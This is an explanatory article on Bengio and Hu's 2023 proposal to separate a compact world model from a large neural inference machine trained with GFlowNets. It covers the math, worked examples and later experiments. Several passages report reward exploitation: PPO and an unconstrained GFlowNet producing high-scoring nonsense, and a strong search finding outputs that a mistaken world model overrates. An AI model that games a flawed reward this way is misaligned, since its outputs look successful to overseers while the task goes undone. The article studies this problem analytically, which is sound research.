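# Bengio and Hu's 2023 proposal to separate the world model from the inference machine

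## What did Bengio and Hu argue in March 2023?

In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio and his PhD student Edward J. Hu published the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They argued that large language models use one neural network for two jobs, holding knowledge of the world and finding answers that fit that knowledge. They proposed separating the jobs, so that a compact world model holds the knowledge and a very large neural network, the inference machine, finds the answers.

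The proposal came out of Bengio's lab at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning and a Turing Award winner. Hu had earlier worked on large models at Microsoft, where he contributed to LoRA, a way of adapting them to new tasks with relatively little compute, and, according to Deep Tech Week, to μTransfer, a way of choosing the settings for very large training runs.

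### Language models, scaling and overfitting

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, or weights, come from training and not from hand-written rules. When the network makes a mistake on a training example, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. For a language model, the task in the first stage of training is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, write the objective as

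max log p_θ(w_{k+1} | w_1, …, w_k)

Here w_1 to w_k are the tokens so far, θ stands for the weights, and the vertical bar means "given". Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the token that came next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives a probability for the whole passage. The formula rewards likely text and has no term for whether the text is true.

A probability distribution over answers assigns each possible answer a probability, and these add up to one. A sensible person explaining why a road is wet might give rain 0.8, a street-cleaning truck 0.15 and a burst pipe 0.05. Statisticians call the peaks of such a distribution its modes. The distribution is more useful than the single best guess because it also includes the burst pipe, at roughly the right probability.

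In early 2023, "scaling" mostly meant training larger networks on more data with more computing power. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how the word has since also come to include reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the computing power a model uses while it answers.

Overfitting happens when a network fits the accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern, and then does badly on new ones. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, a paper the post relies on heavily, worry about a version that is harder to spot, in which a network does well on new examples of the familiar kind but fails when circumstances change. They contrast "This year's GDP is 1.05 times last year's", which may fit one country's records well but fails when the economy changes, with E = mc², which continues to hold. Many solutions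 fit any finite set of data equally well, so a learner needs some preference among them, which researchers call an inductive bias.

### Reasoning as knowledge plus inference

Bengio and Hu define reasoning as asking and answering questions using a source of knowledge. The answering part is inference, which they formally define as finding modes of the distribution P(solution | query, knowledge), meaning the most probable solutions given a question and a body of knowledge. (AI companies also use "inference" more broadly, for running any trained model.) A solution can include both the answer and the explanation that connects the question to it.

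A world model's knowledge has to come from data, which are limited. Bengio and Hu therefore appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that works. They argue that a world model should hold just enough pieces of knowledge to explain the observations and reuse each piece as widely as it can, because compact explanations tend to carry over to unseen cases. The model could be a neural network instead of a list of rules. The network would compute a function E(query, solution) that measures how compatible a proposed answer is with a question, and it might be used alongside the more formal knowledge of science and databases. The amount of real data would still limit how much of its capacity the network could use without overfitting.

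Bengio and Hu argue that inference needs a large neural network. If an answer takes ten steps, with a hundred pieces of knowledge to choose from at each, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations. Exact inference has to go through all of them, so it becomes intractable even with a modest amount of knowledge. Classical search methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which tries many candidates and keeps improving on them, avoid checking every combination but start over with each new question. Bengio and Hu prefer amortized inference, which means doing the search once, during training, so that a network can later answer new questions quickly. They compare it to a scientist who practises problems through two decades of schooling and becomes much faster at hard ones. A larger network gives a better approximation, so they want to use scale for inference. It also needs a great many training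 examples, which they expect to generate by querying the world model, limited only by computing power.

If a single network does both world modeling and inference and is trained end to end, one training signal shapes everything between input and output. The network has to be large to do inference, and the same weights hold its knowledge, but nothing in particular keeps that knowledge compact. The network may then fit its data with an implicit world model much more complicated than the facts require, which would help explain why language models sometimes fail on new cases that people handle easily.

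Bengio and Hu hedge this step with "might" and "can", and they report no experiment that isolates it. They cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, as evidence that further scaling would not cure the errors. The most doubtful part of the argument is the move from spare capacity to a bad world model, because a large network can overfit but does not have to. Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", and accept that the advantage of these biases may shrink when the dataset is very large. If so, a single network with enough varied data could still acquire decent knowledge, and the disagreement is about how much data is enough and how the network behaves on inputs far from that data.

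### The example of Go

The rules of the board game Go are few and simple, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. Bengio explained this example in an interview that the podcast Eye on AI released in April 2023. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, needs only the rules and the scoring method, and no further interaction with the world. But finding the exact best move is exponentially hard, so a large network has to learn to approximate it by playing against itself under the rules.

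This description fits AlphaGo Zero (2017) better than its predecessors, which were first trained to imitate human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program only the rules. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, a tree search uses the network to look ahead and usually finds stronger moves than the network's own first choices. The algorithm then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winners, and the improved network guides the next round of search. This is amortization, because training gradually stores the results of search in the network's weights. The largest version had 40 residual blocks, each a small stack of layers, and learned from 29 million games against itself.

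The results support part of Bengio's picture. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves, and it predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network but played worse. Amortization did not make search unnecessary, though. When the AlphaGo Zero network simply played the move it ranked highest, with no lookahead, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search it reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75 percent chance of winning. Bengio and Hu write that hard problems rule out classical search methods at run time, but in Go the best player used a large network and search together.

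Go is also an unusually easy case, because the programmers could supply exact and complete rules. It shows that a small amount of knowledge can require a great deal of inference. It doesn't show whether a machine can learn a small, correct world model of baking or medicine from messy data.

### What the world model should be like

Bengio and Hu want the world model to be modular, to represent uncertainty and to capture causes.

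Modularity means knowledge comes in pieces that a system can reuse and change separately, much as programmers reuse functions. If a new law moves traffic to the other side of the road, a driver changes one piece of what she knows and keeps the rest, so she needs very little new data to adapt.

Many world models fit any finite set of data, so a system that settles on one of them can be confidently wrong. Bengio said in the interview that a system with several models can go ahead where they agree and be careful where they disagree. Having several also helps it judge which new data would be most useful. He then drew a consequence that he called "mind twisting". If no one theory deserves full trust, the world model should be pictured as a generative network that produces the pieces of theory needed for a given question, rather than a single fixed network. It should produce each piece about as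 often as the evidence warrants, and each piece should supply a measure of how well an answer or an observation fits. He admitted that this was the opposite of what he had said a few minutes before. The change loosens the proposal considerably, because it still separates stating a checkable theory from finding answers that satisfy it, but similar neural networks may do both.

Causal knowledge is useful because it covers situations that the data do not. Rain makes roads wet, but wetting a road does not make it rain, and a record of how often the two occur together would not show which causes the other. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions, which are actions that set or change a variable. It therefore represents a huge family of distributions, one per intervention, including interventions that nobody has tried. In the interview, Bengio gave the example that he has never driven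 off a cliff but can work out in his head what would happen if he did.

### The appeal to global workspace theory

Much of the case for compactness and modularity rests on a comparison with the brain. In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain is a collection of specialist processes that run in parallel and mostly without awareness. Only a little information can enter a shared workspace at a time, and the workspace broadcasts it to all the specialists. Goyal and Bengio think this bottleneck makes the specialists learn a common language, so that the brain can swap one for another and combine old knowledge in new ways. Bengio and Hu say the bottleneck "forces a compact and modular world model", and they cite the theory as a reason to believe that current large systems do not think as humans do.

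The analogy is too weak to support that. Global workspace theory is about conscious access, and it is still unsettled. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered test with 256 participants. The neural version of the theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappears, and they generally did not find one. Their test concerned the brain regions that the theory singles out and mostly did not address its computational core, which is the part Bengio and Hu borrow. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the theory's proponents have published their own interpretation of the data.

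A discovery of July 2026 is more awkward for the post. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activity patterns inside the company's model Claude that carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, and that many parts of the network read. The researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and got the answer 6 where the model would have given 8. Nobody designed this structure. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, who are among the theory's leading proponents, stress that the original architecture had no such division and that training produced it because it was useful. They also list differences from the brain, such as the lack of self-sustaining activity. Still, if an ordinary network can grow something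 like a workspace unaided, the theory cannot show that language models need a different design. (A workspace is a channel for sharing information, so its presence in Claude does not show that Claude's knowledge is compact either.)

Building a bottleneck into a network may help, but the evidence is slim. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), a small workspace model coped with new values, while two standard kinds of network, an LSTM and a Transformer, overfitted. But He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested several networks with built-in workspaces and found that one had learned to barely use its broadcast.

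### What the post recommends, and what it opposes

For the short term, Bengio and Hu suggest working with existing language models and encouraging the world model inside them to be more modular and to represent uncertainty and causality. That requires a better understanding of how the models work. They also raise the possibility of an inner voice, which is text that the model produces for itself to help explain the words before or after it. For the long term, they advise separating the world model from the inference machine and training the two together. Their lab had developed generative flow networks for this purpose, a way of training a network to build answers step by step.

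Bengio and Hu begin by granting that scaling works very well, and they warn against building knowledge directly into AI systems if doing so makes them less scalable. They attribute the failure of classical symbolic AI to its lack of a powerful inference machine. They object to requiring a single network to serve as both world model and inference machine, not to scaling itself.

In the interview, Bengio said the inference machine would be a network much like a large language model, but instead of "imitating what humans have said" it would pick pieces of knowledge or of a solution and receive a reward if they fit together. In mathematics, the world model would check that each step of a proof is valid, and a proof with an invented step would score very badly. He said language models are coherent because they are trained on so much text by people who tend to be coherent. People also write to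 persuade, so a model that imitates them well will not always produce the truth.

The objections to imitation and to the single network are separable. A developer could move away from imitation by rewarding one large network for correct answers, but knowledge and inference would still share the same weights. A developer could also build a separate world model and train it only on human text.

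## How would the inference machine learn from the world model?

The inference machine would learn by proposing answers, which the world model scores by how well they fit its knowledge. Training repeatedly adjusts the inference machine's network using these scores, so no one has to supply correct answers. The training method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Most methods that learn from scores look for the single best answer, whereas a GFlowNet should produce every good answer, each with a frequency proportional to its score.

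### Searching in advance

A system with a world model could also search for an answer each time someone asks a question. Bengio and Hu reject two standard ways of doing so. A*, a method from classical AI, extends partial solutions, always continuing with the one whose estimated total cost is lowest. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from some candidate and keeps proposing small random changes, which it accepts more readily when they improve the score. If it runs long enough, it visits each candidate in proportion to its probability.

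MCMC may need to run for a very long time. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the good answers to a hard question often occupy tiny regions far apart. MCMC moves by small changes, so it has to cross a wide stretch of bad answers to get from one region to another, and the time this takes can grow exponentially. Bengio and Hu add that an animal in immediate danger cannot wait for such a search.

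Amortization moves most of the computation into training. If training takes as much computing power as a million searches, it is wasteful for answering one question but worthwhile for a system that will answer a billion. The network's quick answer only approximates what a full search would find, and it may be poor on questions unlike those in training. The network can also generalize to some extent. Jain and colleagues describe a search that has found three peaks lying on a regular grid. A network that learned from those attempts may guess where the fourth peak is, while MCMC would have to find it by chance.

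Bengio's later work is less strict about search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the Scientist AI proposal, allows extra computation at answer time to refine the network's first estimate, the way AlphaGo uses tree search.

### How a GFlowNet builds an answer

A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, a proof or an explanation, one piece at a time. The tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) uses a Lego boat as its example. The state is the bricks on the table so far, starting with none. Each action adds one brick, except for an exit action that ends the building. The finished object then receives a reward, a non-negative number that is higher for objects that look more like boats. The sequence of states from the empty table to the finished object is a trajectory. A neural network computes the policy, which gives the probability of each action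 in each state.

Building in steps keeps each choice small. With ten possible bricks and thirty steps there are 10^30 sequences, but the network only ever chooses among ten things. The goal of training is

P(x) = R(x) / Z

where P(x) is the probability that the policy ends with object x, R(x) is the reward of x, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. An object with twice the reward should turn up twice as often.

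The trouble is Z. A world model can score any one boat, but nobody can add up the scores of all of them. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, get round this by making Z one more number for training to estimate. Their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, applies to one trajectory τ at a time. For a trajectory that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_n and ends with the object x = s_n, it is

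L(τ) = ( ln [ Z_θ × P_F(s_1 | s_0) × … × P_F(s_n | s_{n−1}) / ( R(x) × P_B(s_0 | s_1) × … × P_B(s_{n−1} | s_n) ) ] )²

- θ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts, and Z_θ is the current estimate of Z.
- P_F(s_t | s_{t−1}), the forward policy, is the probability of moving from state s_{t−1} to state s_t. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole trajectory.
- R(x) is the reward of the finished object.
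- P_B(s_{t−1} | s_t), the backward policy, is the probability that the state before s_t was s_{t−1}. Multiplied together, these give this trajectory's share of x's reward.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which is zero when the ratio inside the brackets is 1. Squaring it makes errors in both directions count.

A builder can often make the same object in several orders. Without a backward policy, it would produce objects with more possible orders too often. The backward policy prevents this by dividing an object's reward among those orders. If two orders lead to the same molecule, for example, each can get half of the molecule's reward. Designers can fix these shares in advance or let the network learn them.

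If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the inference machine samples each object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x). Zero loss on a trajectory means that Z_θ times the trajectory's probability equals R(x) times its share. The shares of all the trajectories that end in x sum to one, so adding up this equation over those trajectories gives Z_θ × P(x) = R(x). The probabilities of all objects also sum to one, so adding up over objects shows that Z_θ equals the total reward, even though nobody computed that total.

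### A worked example

A small example uses the four two-digit binary strings, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, which total 10. The network writes the left digit first, so only one route leads to each string and every P_B equals 1.

| String | Reward | Target probability | Correct steps | Loss of a uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 1/3 | 0.84 |
| 01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 × 2/3 | 0.05 |
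| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 3/7 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 4/7 | 0.22 |

Strings that begin with 1 hold 7 of the 10 units of reward, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7. Of those 7 units, 4 belong to 11, so after a 1 the next digit should be 1 with probability 4/7. Multiplying the two gives 11 a probability of 0.4, which equals its share of the total reward. The "flow" in the method's name comes from an analogy with water in pipes. If 10 litres enter at the empty string, 7 flow to 1, and 4 of those reach 11.

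An untrained network might choose each digit by a fair coin toss and so produce each string with probability 0.25. With Z_θ fixed at 10, its loss on 11 is (ln(10 × 0.25 / 4))², or about 0.22. The ratio inside the logarithm is below 1, so the network produces 11 too rarely, and training raises the probability of the two steps that lead to it. On 00 the ratio is 2.5, so training lowers the probability of the steps that lead there. If the policy were right but Z_θ were 5, the ratio would be 0.5 for every string, and raising Z_θ would correct it.

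A reward maximizer would always write 11, the most probable string, and never the other three, which together have 60 percent of the probability. Suppose the strings stand for four explanations of a patient's symptoms, and a drug is safe only if 11 is true. The maximizer would lead a doctor to think the drug is safe, while samples in the right proportions would show a 60 percent chance of harm. In the Eye on AI interview, Bengio said that standard reinforcement learning, faced with a million theories that fit equally well, "will pick one theory and be happy".

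Variety also helps when the reward only approximates what people want. Jain and colleagues give the example of drug design, where the reward is often an estimate of how tightly a molecule binds to a target protein. The estimate has errors, and the tightest binder may also bind to other proteins and be toxic, so a chemist is better off with several quite different candidates.

Proportional sampling has a weakness too. If a million mediocre objects have a reward of 0.001 each, their rewards total 1,000, and one excellent object with a reward of 4 will almost never appear. Designers can sharpen the reward to prevent this. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as R(x) = e^(−E(x)/T), where the energy E(x) is low for good objects and T is a temperature. Lowering T from 1 to 1/2 squares every reward. In the binary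 example, the rewards become 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the share of 11 rises from 40 to 53 percent. However, the frequencies then no longer match the original probabilities.

### Where the reward comes from

In Bengio's proof-checking example, the state is the proof so far, an action adds a line, and the finished object is a complete proof. The world model holds the permitted moves, for instance that x + y may become y + x, and its verdict on the proof is the reward. (Even for an invalid proof the reward cannot be exactly zero, because the loss divides by R(x).)

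The division of labour makes sense here, because the checker goes through each line only once, while the prover has to search. Still, if the reward depended only on validity, a proof full of pointless lines would earn as much as a short one. There are far more padded proofs than short ones, so the world model would also have to give shorter proofs a higher reward.

Few subjects have an exact checker. Bengio and Hu give the example of how to make fluffy brioche, where the score would measure how well a recipe agrees with all the relevant knowledge about baking. For explanations, a natural reward from probability theory is the prior (how plausible the explanation was beforehand) times the likelihood (how probable it makes the observation). Suppose, on a given morning, that rain has a prior of 0.16 and always wets the road, a street-cleaning truck has a prior of 0.05 and wets it 60 percent of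 the time, and a burst pipe has a prior of 0.01 and always wets it. The rewards are 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, which total 0.2, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet explaining a wet road would propose rain 80 percent of the time, the truck 15 percent and the pipe 5 percent. These are the Bayesian posterior probabilities, which combine prior plausibility with the data.

A single network can handle many questions by taking the question as an extra input, which makes Z_θ a function of the question.

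### Training the two parts together

A world model learned from data must be fitted to data that rarely include explanations. A photograph, for example, comes without an explanation of what is happening in it. Such an explanation is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain what is observed. Fitting the world model would be fairly easy if the explanations were known, and a machine could infer them if it already had a good world model. Expectation-maximization, a statistical method from 1977, handles this circular dependence by alternating between inferring the latent variables and fitting the model.

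Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, adapted expectation-maximization to GFlowNets. They first train the GFlowNet to propose explanations z for an observation x, with the reward p(z) × p(x | z), the prior times the likelihood under the current world model. They then sample explanations from the GFlowNet, adjust the world model to give those explanations and observations a higher joint probability, and repeat both steps. In Bengio's version, the inference machine generates a story about an image, the world model scores how well the story fits the image, and the world model is then trained on the pair to learn which stories go with which images.

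Alternating between training the world model and training the inference machine makes the inference machine's task harder, because each change to the world model changes the rewards. It also risks self-confirmation. If the inference machine proposes only one kind of explanation, the world model adapts to that kind and then rewards it even more. One countermeasure is the sleep phase, in which the world model generates an explanation and an observation that would follow from it, and the inference machine learns to recover the explanation from the observation. This exposes the inference machine to kinds of explanation it would otherwise neglect, but it helps only if the generated observations resemble real ones.

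The procedure also fits a single world model, the one that makes the data most probable, while Bengio wanted a distribution over many. To get one, a GFlowNet has to generate the world models themselves, with a reward for how well each accounts for the whole dataset. In the interview, he described early work along these lines, in which the network generates diagrams of which variables cause which.

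### Do unlimited queries prevent overfitting?

Querying the world model can produce as many "fake examples" as computing power allows, so Bengio and Hu conclude that the inference machine could be very large "without fear of" overfitting. The GFlowNet tutorial makes almost as strong a claim, that underfitting "is the real danger, instead."

The argument is sound within limits. The inference machine has no fixed set of examples to memorize, and if it gets an answer wrong, another query to the world model can expose the error. But because queries only check the inference machine against the world model, they cannot reveal that the world model is wrong.

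Suppose that, in the binary-string example, 11 deserves a reward of 1 but the world model gives it 4. The correct probability of 11 is then 1/7, or about 14 percent, but a perfectly trained machine will write it 40 percent of the time, with zero loss. More queries and a larger network will only reproduce the mistake more exactly. Errors can even grow, because a powerful search is good at finding outputs that the world model rewards too highly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls these "false treasures" and relies on averaging over many theories to make them less harmful, which helps only if the theories make different mistakes. The separation moves the danger of overfitting from the inference machine to the world model, which still depends on real data. Whether this is a gain depends on Bengio and Hu's other claim, that the world model can be compact enough to need much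 less data.

The other limit is that a GFlowNet has to find good answers before it can learn from them, whereas a generative model usually trains on examples of what it should produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the task to looking for all the mountains in the world with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Suppose a theorem has one valid ten-line proof, with a hundred options at each line. Random guessing would find it about once in 10^20 attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second. A network can do far better if it has learned from easier theorems which steps tend to work, or if it receives partial rewards for partly correct proofs. This requires that there be a pattern to learn and that training has covered enough of it.

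Worse, the loss may not reveal this failure. A network for the binary strings might almost never start with 1, writing 00 a third of the time and 01 two thirds of the time, with a Z_θ of 3. Its loss on both strings would be essentially zero, even though it had missed 70 percent of the reward. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) makes the general point that the measured loss can make training look finished while the network is badly wrong about answers it has not found.

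This can happen even in simple settings. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) uses a single chain of states in which the only choice is to stop or continue, with a high reward at the far end. A GFlowNet that learned only from its own attempts failed to converge in a reasonable time. If the network starts out equally likely to stop or continue at each state, about one attempt in a billion gets through thirty states.

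*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how far the samples can be from the right proportions, but the bounds assume that training covers the range of possible trajectories. Other work aims to improve that coverage. *Mixture of GFlowNets* trains a population of networks that should miss different answers, and *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) trains networks in sequence, so that later ones concentrate on what earlier ones left out. Both approaches improve the odds of finding the good answers, but neither guarantees finding them all.

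### How new is the method?

Bengio and Hu call GFlowNets a "novel probabilistic framework" that uses ideas from variational inference and reinforcement learning. Later work has shown that GFlowNets are more closely related to both than Bengio and Hu describe.

Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by adjusting a simpler one to make the gap between them as small as possible. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) compared it with trajectory balance for networks that train on their own attempts. On average, both methods adjust the forward policy in the same way, apart from a constant factor, when variational inference measures the gap with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends this match to a family of such measures.

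GFlowNets and variational methods differ in practice when training is off-policy, meaning that the network learns from attempts it didn't generate itself. These might come from a policy that explores more, or from taking a known good answer apart backwards. Variational methods then have to reweight each attempt to correct for its origin, which GFlowNets don't need to do, and the weights can vary so much that learning becomes very noisy. In tests on inferring causal diagrams, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) found that the reweighted variational method became much less accurate as the problems grew more complex, while off-policy GFlowNets remained accurate. Being able to train well off-policy is an advantage because a network that learns only from its own attempts easily misses good answers.

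GFlowNets overlap even more with reinforcement learning. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning scores a policy on both its reward and its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. In the binary example, suppose a policy's score is its average ln R plus the entropy of its output. Always writing 11 scores ln 4, or 1.39, and choosing uniformly at random scores 2.18. The GFlowNet's target proportions score ln 10, or 2.30, which is the highest possible score, so the two methods have the same solution here.

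The inventors of GFlowNets knew this, but said the match worked only when a single route leads to each object. With several routes, the entropy method produces each object in proportion to its reward times its number of routes, so objects with many routes appear too often. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding ln P_B to the reward at each step corrects the excess and removes the restriction. Standard algorithms with this correction matched or beat established GFlowNet training on several tasks. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) then showed that trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, with a corrected reward. The paper, which Bengio co-wrote, describes the two frameworks as "one and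 the same" up to that correction. By 2025 Mahfoud and colleagues, again including Bengio, were simply calling GFlowNets a deep reinforcement learning method.

GFlowNets are therefore best seen as a useful version of existing methods that conveniently handles off-policy training and multiple routes to the same answer. This makes the proposal less dependent on them, because a developer could train a separate inference machine with other entropy-regularized algorithms, though the problem of finding good answers would remain.

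## What have experiments and later AI progress shown?

GFlowNets work well as inference machines on small problems, and since 2023 researchers have used them to train language models to reason. There is much less evidence for separating the world model from the inference machine, because these experiments do not compare a separated system with a single network. Bengio and Hu predicted that further scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable. Their forecast was too pessimistic about reasoning, although much of the later progress in reasoning came from training that resembles part of their proposal.

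### Two models trained together

The closest test of the proposal, *GFlowNet-EM*, appeared in February 2023, a month before the post. Hu and colleagues trained a world model and a GFlowNet together. In the basic version, the world model learns only while the GFlowNet's recent loss is below a threshold, so that the GFlowNet can keep up with its changes.

The simplest experiment uses points grouped around four centres, in four small clusters at fixed positions around each. The world model has to find the centres. Clusters from different centres can overlap, so a point's centre and cluster have to be inferred together. A common shortcut is to infer them separately, and the world model trained that way reached an average log-likelihood of −7.26 per point, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. The GFlowNet version reached −5.77, about the same as the −5.79 from exact calculation. The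 true centres give −5.62.

In a harder experiment, Hu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to learn a grammar from English sentences of up to 20 words. The explanation of a sentence is its parse tree, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the sentence's length. When the probability of each grammar rule doesn't depend on context, efficient exact methods exist, and the best of them did slightly better than the GFlowNet. Hu and colleagues then let a rule's probability depend on the rule above it, so exact sampling required far too much computation. They could still train this richer grammar with the GFlowNet, and it predicted held-out sentences better than any of the simpler grammars. Its trees scored 38.7 out of 100 for agreement with human annotation, compared with 19.0 when they used MCMC for inference.

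The grammar result supports one of Bengio and Hu's claims, that a strong inference machine makes it possible to use a world model that would otherwise be too difficult to work with. On images of handwritten digits, the GFlowNet also beat a standard method that infers explanations in a simpler way, but it took more computing power to train.

However, the rival methods in all three experiments also had a world model and a separate way of inferring explanations. The comparisons therefore show that a GFlowNet is a good inference machine, but they don't show that separating inference from the world model works better than using a single model for both. In addition, the world models were compact largely because the researchers chose their form, including the number of symbols in the grammar.

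### A language model as the world model

Later in 2023, some of the same researchers applied GFlowNets to language models. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu and colleagues first asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. It strongly favoured some of them. They then fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model further, with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward. The model learned to give valid numbers but still favoured some, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, from 3.37 to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵. (Supervised fine-tuning on a list of random numbers would also have worked, as the researchers acknowledge, but for most problems nobody has such a list.)

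The next task was to judge whether a movie review was objective or subjective. For each review, the model generated ten possible reasons, gave an answer for each and took a majority vote. With only 10 labelled examples, supervised fine-tuning reached 64.3 percent accuracy, while GFlowNet training followed by a supervised step reached 75.2 percent. Hu and colleagues emphasize this 10.9-point gain, but GFlowNet training alone reached 71.4 percent, a gain of 7.1 points. The method helped most when labels were very scarce; with 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7 percent against 87.7 percent for GFlowNet training.

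The third task was addition and subtraction with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan the steps. Training used 50 worked demonstrations and another 1,000 problems with only their final answers. All the training problems had three or four numbers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
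| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

Hu and colleagues report a 63 percent advantage over both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. That figure matches the average gap over PPO on problems with three and four numbers, where their method got 85.3 percent correct and PPO got 22.2 percent, but the gap over supervised fine-tuning is about 39 percentage points. The gain on five-number problems is perhaps more impressive because the model had never trained on any, though it still got most of them wrong.

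PPO did badly partly because the reward was poor. The reward was the probability that the original GPT-J assigned to the question, working and answer together, which did not reliably distinguish good working from bad. PPO found high-scoring text that did not even use the calculator correctly. A GFlowNet spreads its attempts over many high-scoring answers, so it depends less on any one of them being right.

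The same pretrained model therefore supplied both the reward and the inference machine's starting weights. The two roles were partly separated, since one copy scored outputs while another learned to propose them. But the world model was an ordinary language model, with any errors it had learned in training, and the inference machine was no larger. The experiment did not test a compact world model. Hu and colleagues write that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM", so it does not address hallucination (making up facts) or miscalibration (confidence that does not match accuracy). Factual errors were among the main problems Bengio and Hu wanted to solve.

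*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to questions about images. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 percent higher than its base model and 10.6 percent higher than a model trained with GRPO, another reward-maximizing algorithm. Again, one model provided both the reward and the starting weights. When the GFlowNet was allowed to explore freely, it drifted into meaningless text to which the reward model assigned high probability. The researchers prevented this by discarding any reasoning that scored too far below a reference written by a stronger model, such as GPT-4o. A language model can evidently serve as the world model, but an outside reference may be needed to keep the inference machine from exploiting its mistakes.

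### Larger language models

Most later work on language models took the reward from an automatic checker instead. In an early attempt with formal proofs, *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model using the proof checker Lean. It solved more of 20 held-out theorems than the base model, but supervised fine-tuning did as well or better.

Off-policy training, which lets a network learn from attempts that its current version did not generate, brought a more practical benefit. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, used it to divide training between computers. Most of them keep generating and scoring answers with slightly outdated copies of the network, while another trains the network on the accumulated results. Standard algorithms alternate between generating and learning because they need fresh attempts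 from the current network. Doing both at once made training at least four times faster, with similar or better performance.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on harder mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4 percent correct across six sets of problems, compared with 43.3 percent with PPO and 38.3 percent with GRPO. Another language model also judged its solutions to be more varied. But PPO did better on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, and both PPO and GRPO did better on another competition set.

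It is also doubtful that FlowRL worked for the reason its inventors gave. The GFlowNet loss requires an estimate of Z, the total reward of all possible answers, and FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate Z for each question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced this network's output with random noise. A 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 36.2 percent on the mathematics problems, slightly above the 35.6 percent it scored with the learned estimate. The extra network has to learn a difficult quantity from scratch in the few hundred updates that the extensively pretrained language model needs. The extra network also made training unstable. In 55 of 421 steps, the gradient, which determines how the weights change, exceeded a million in size, while with GRPO it stayed below about 6. FlowRL failed to converge on two larger models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

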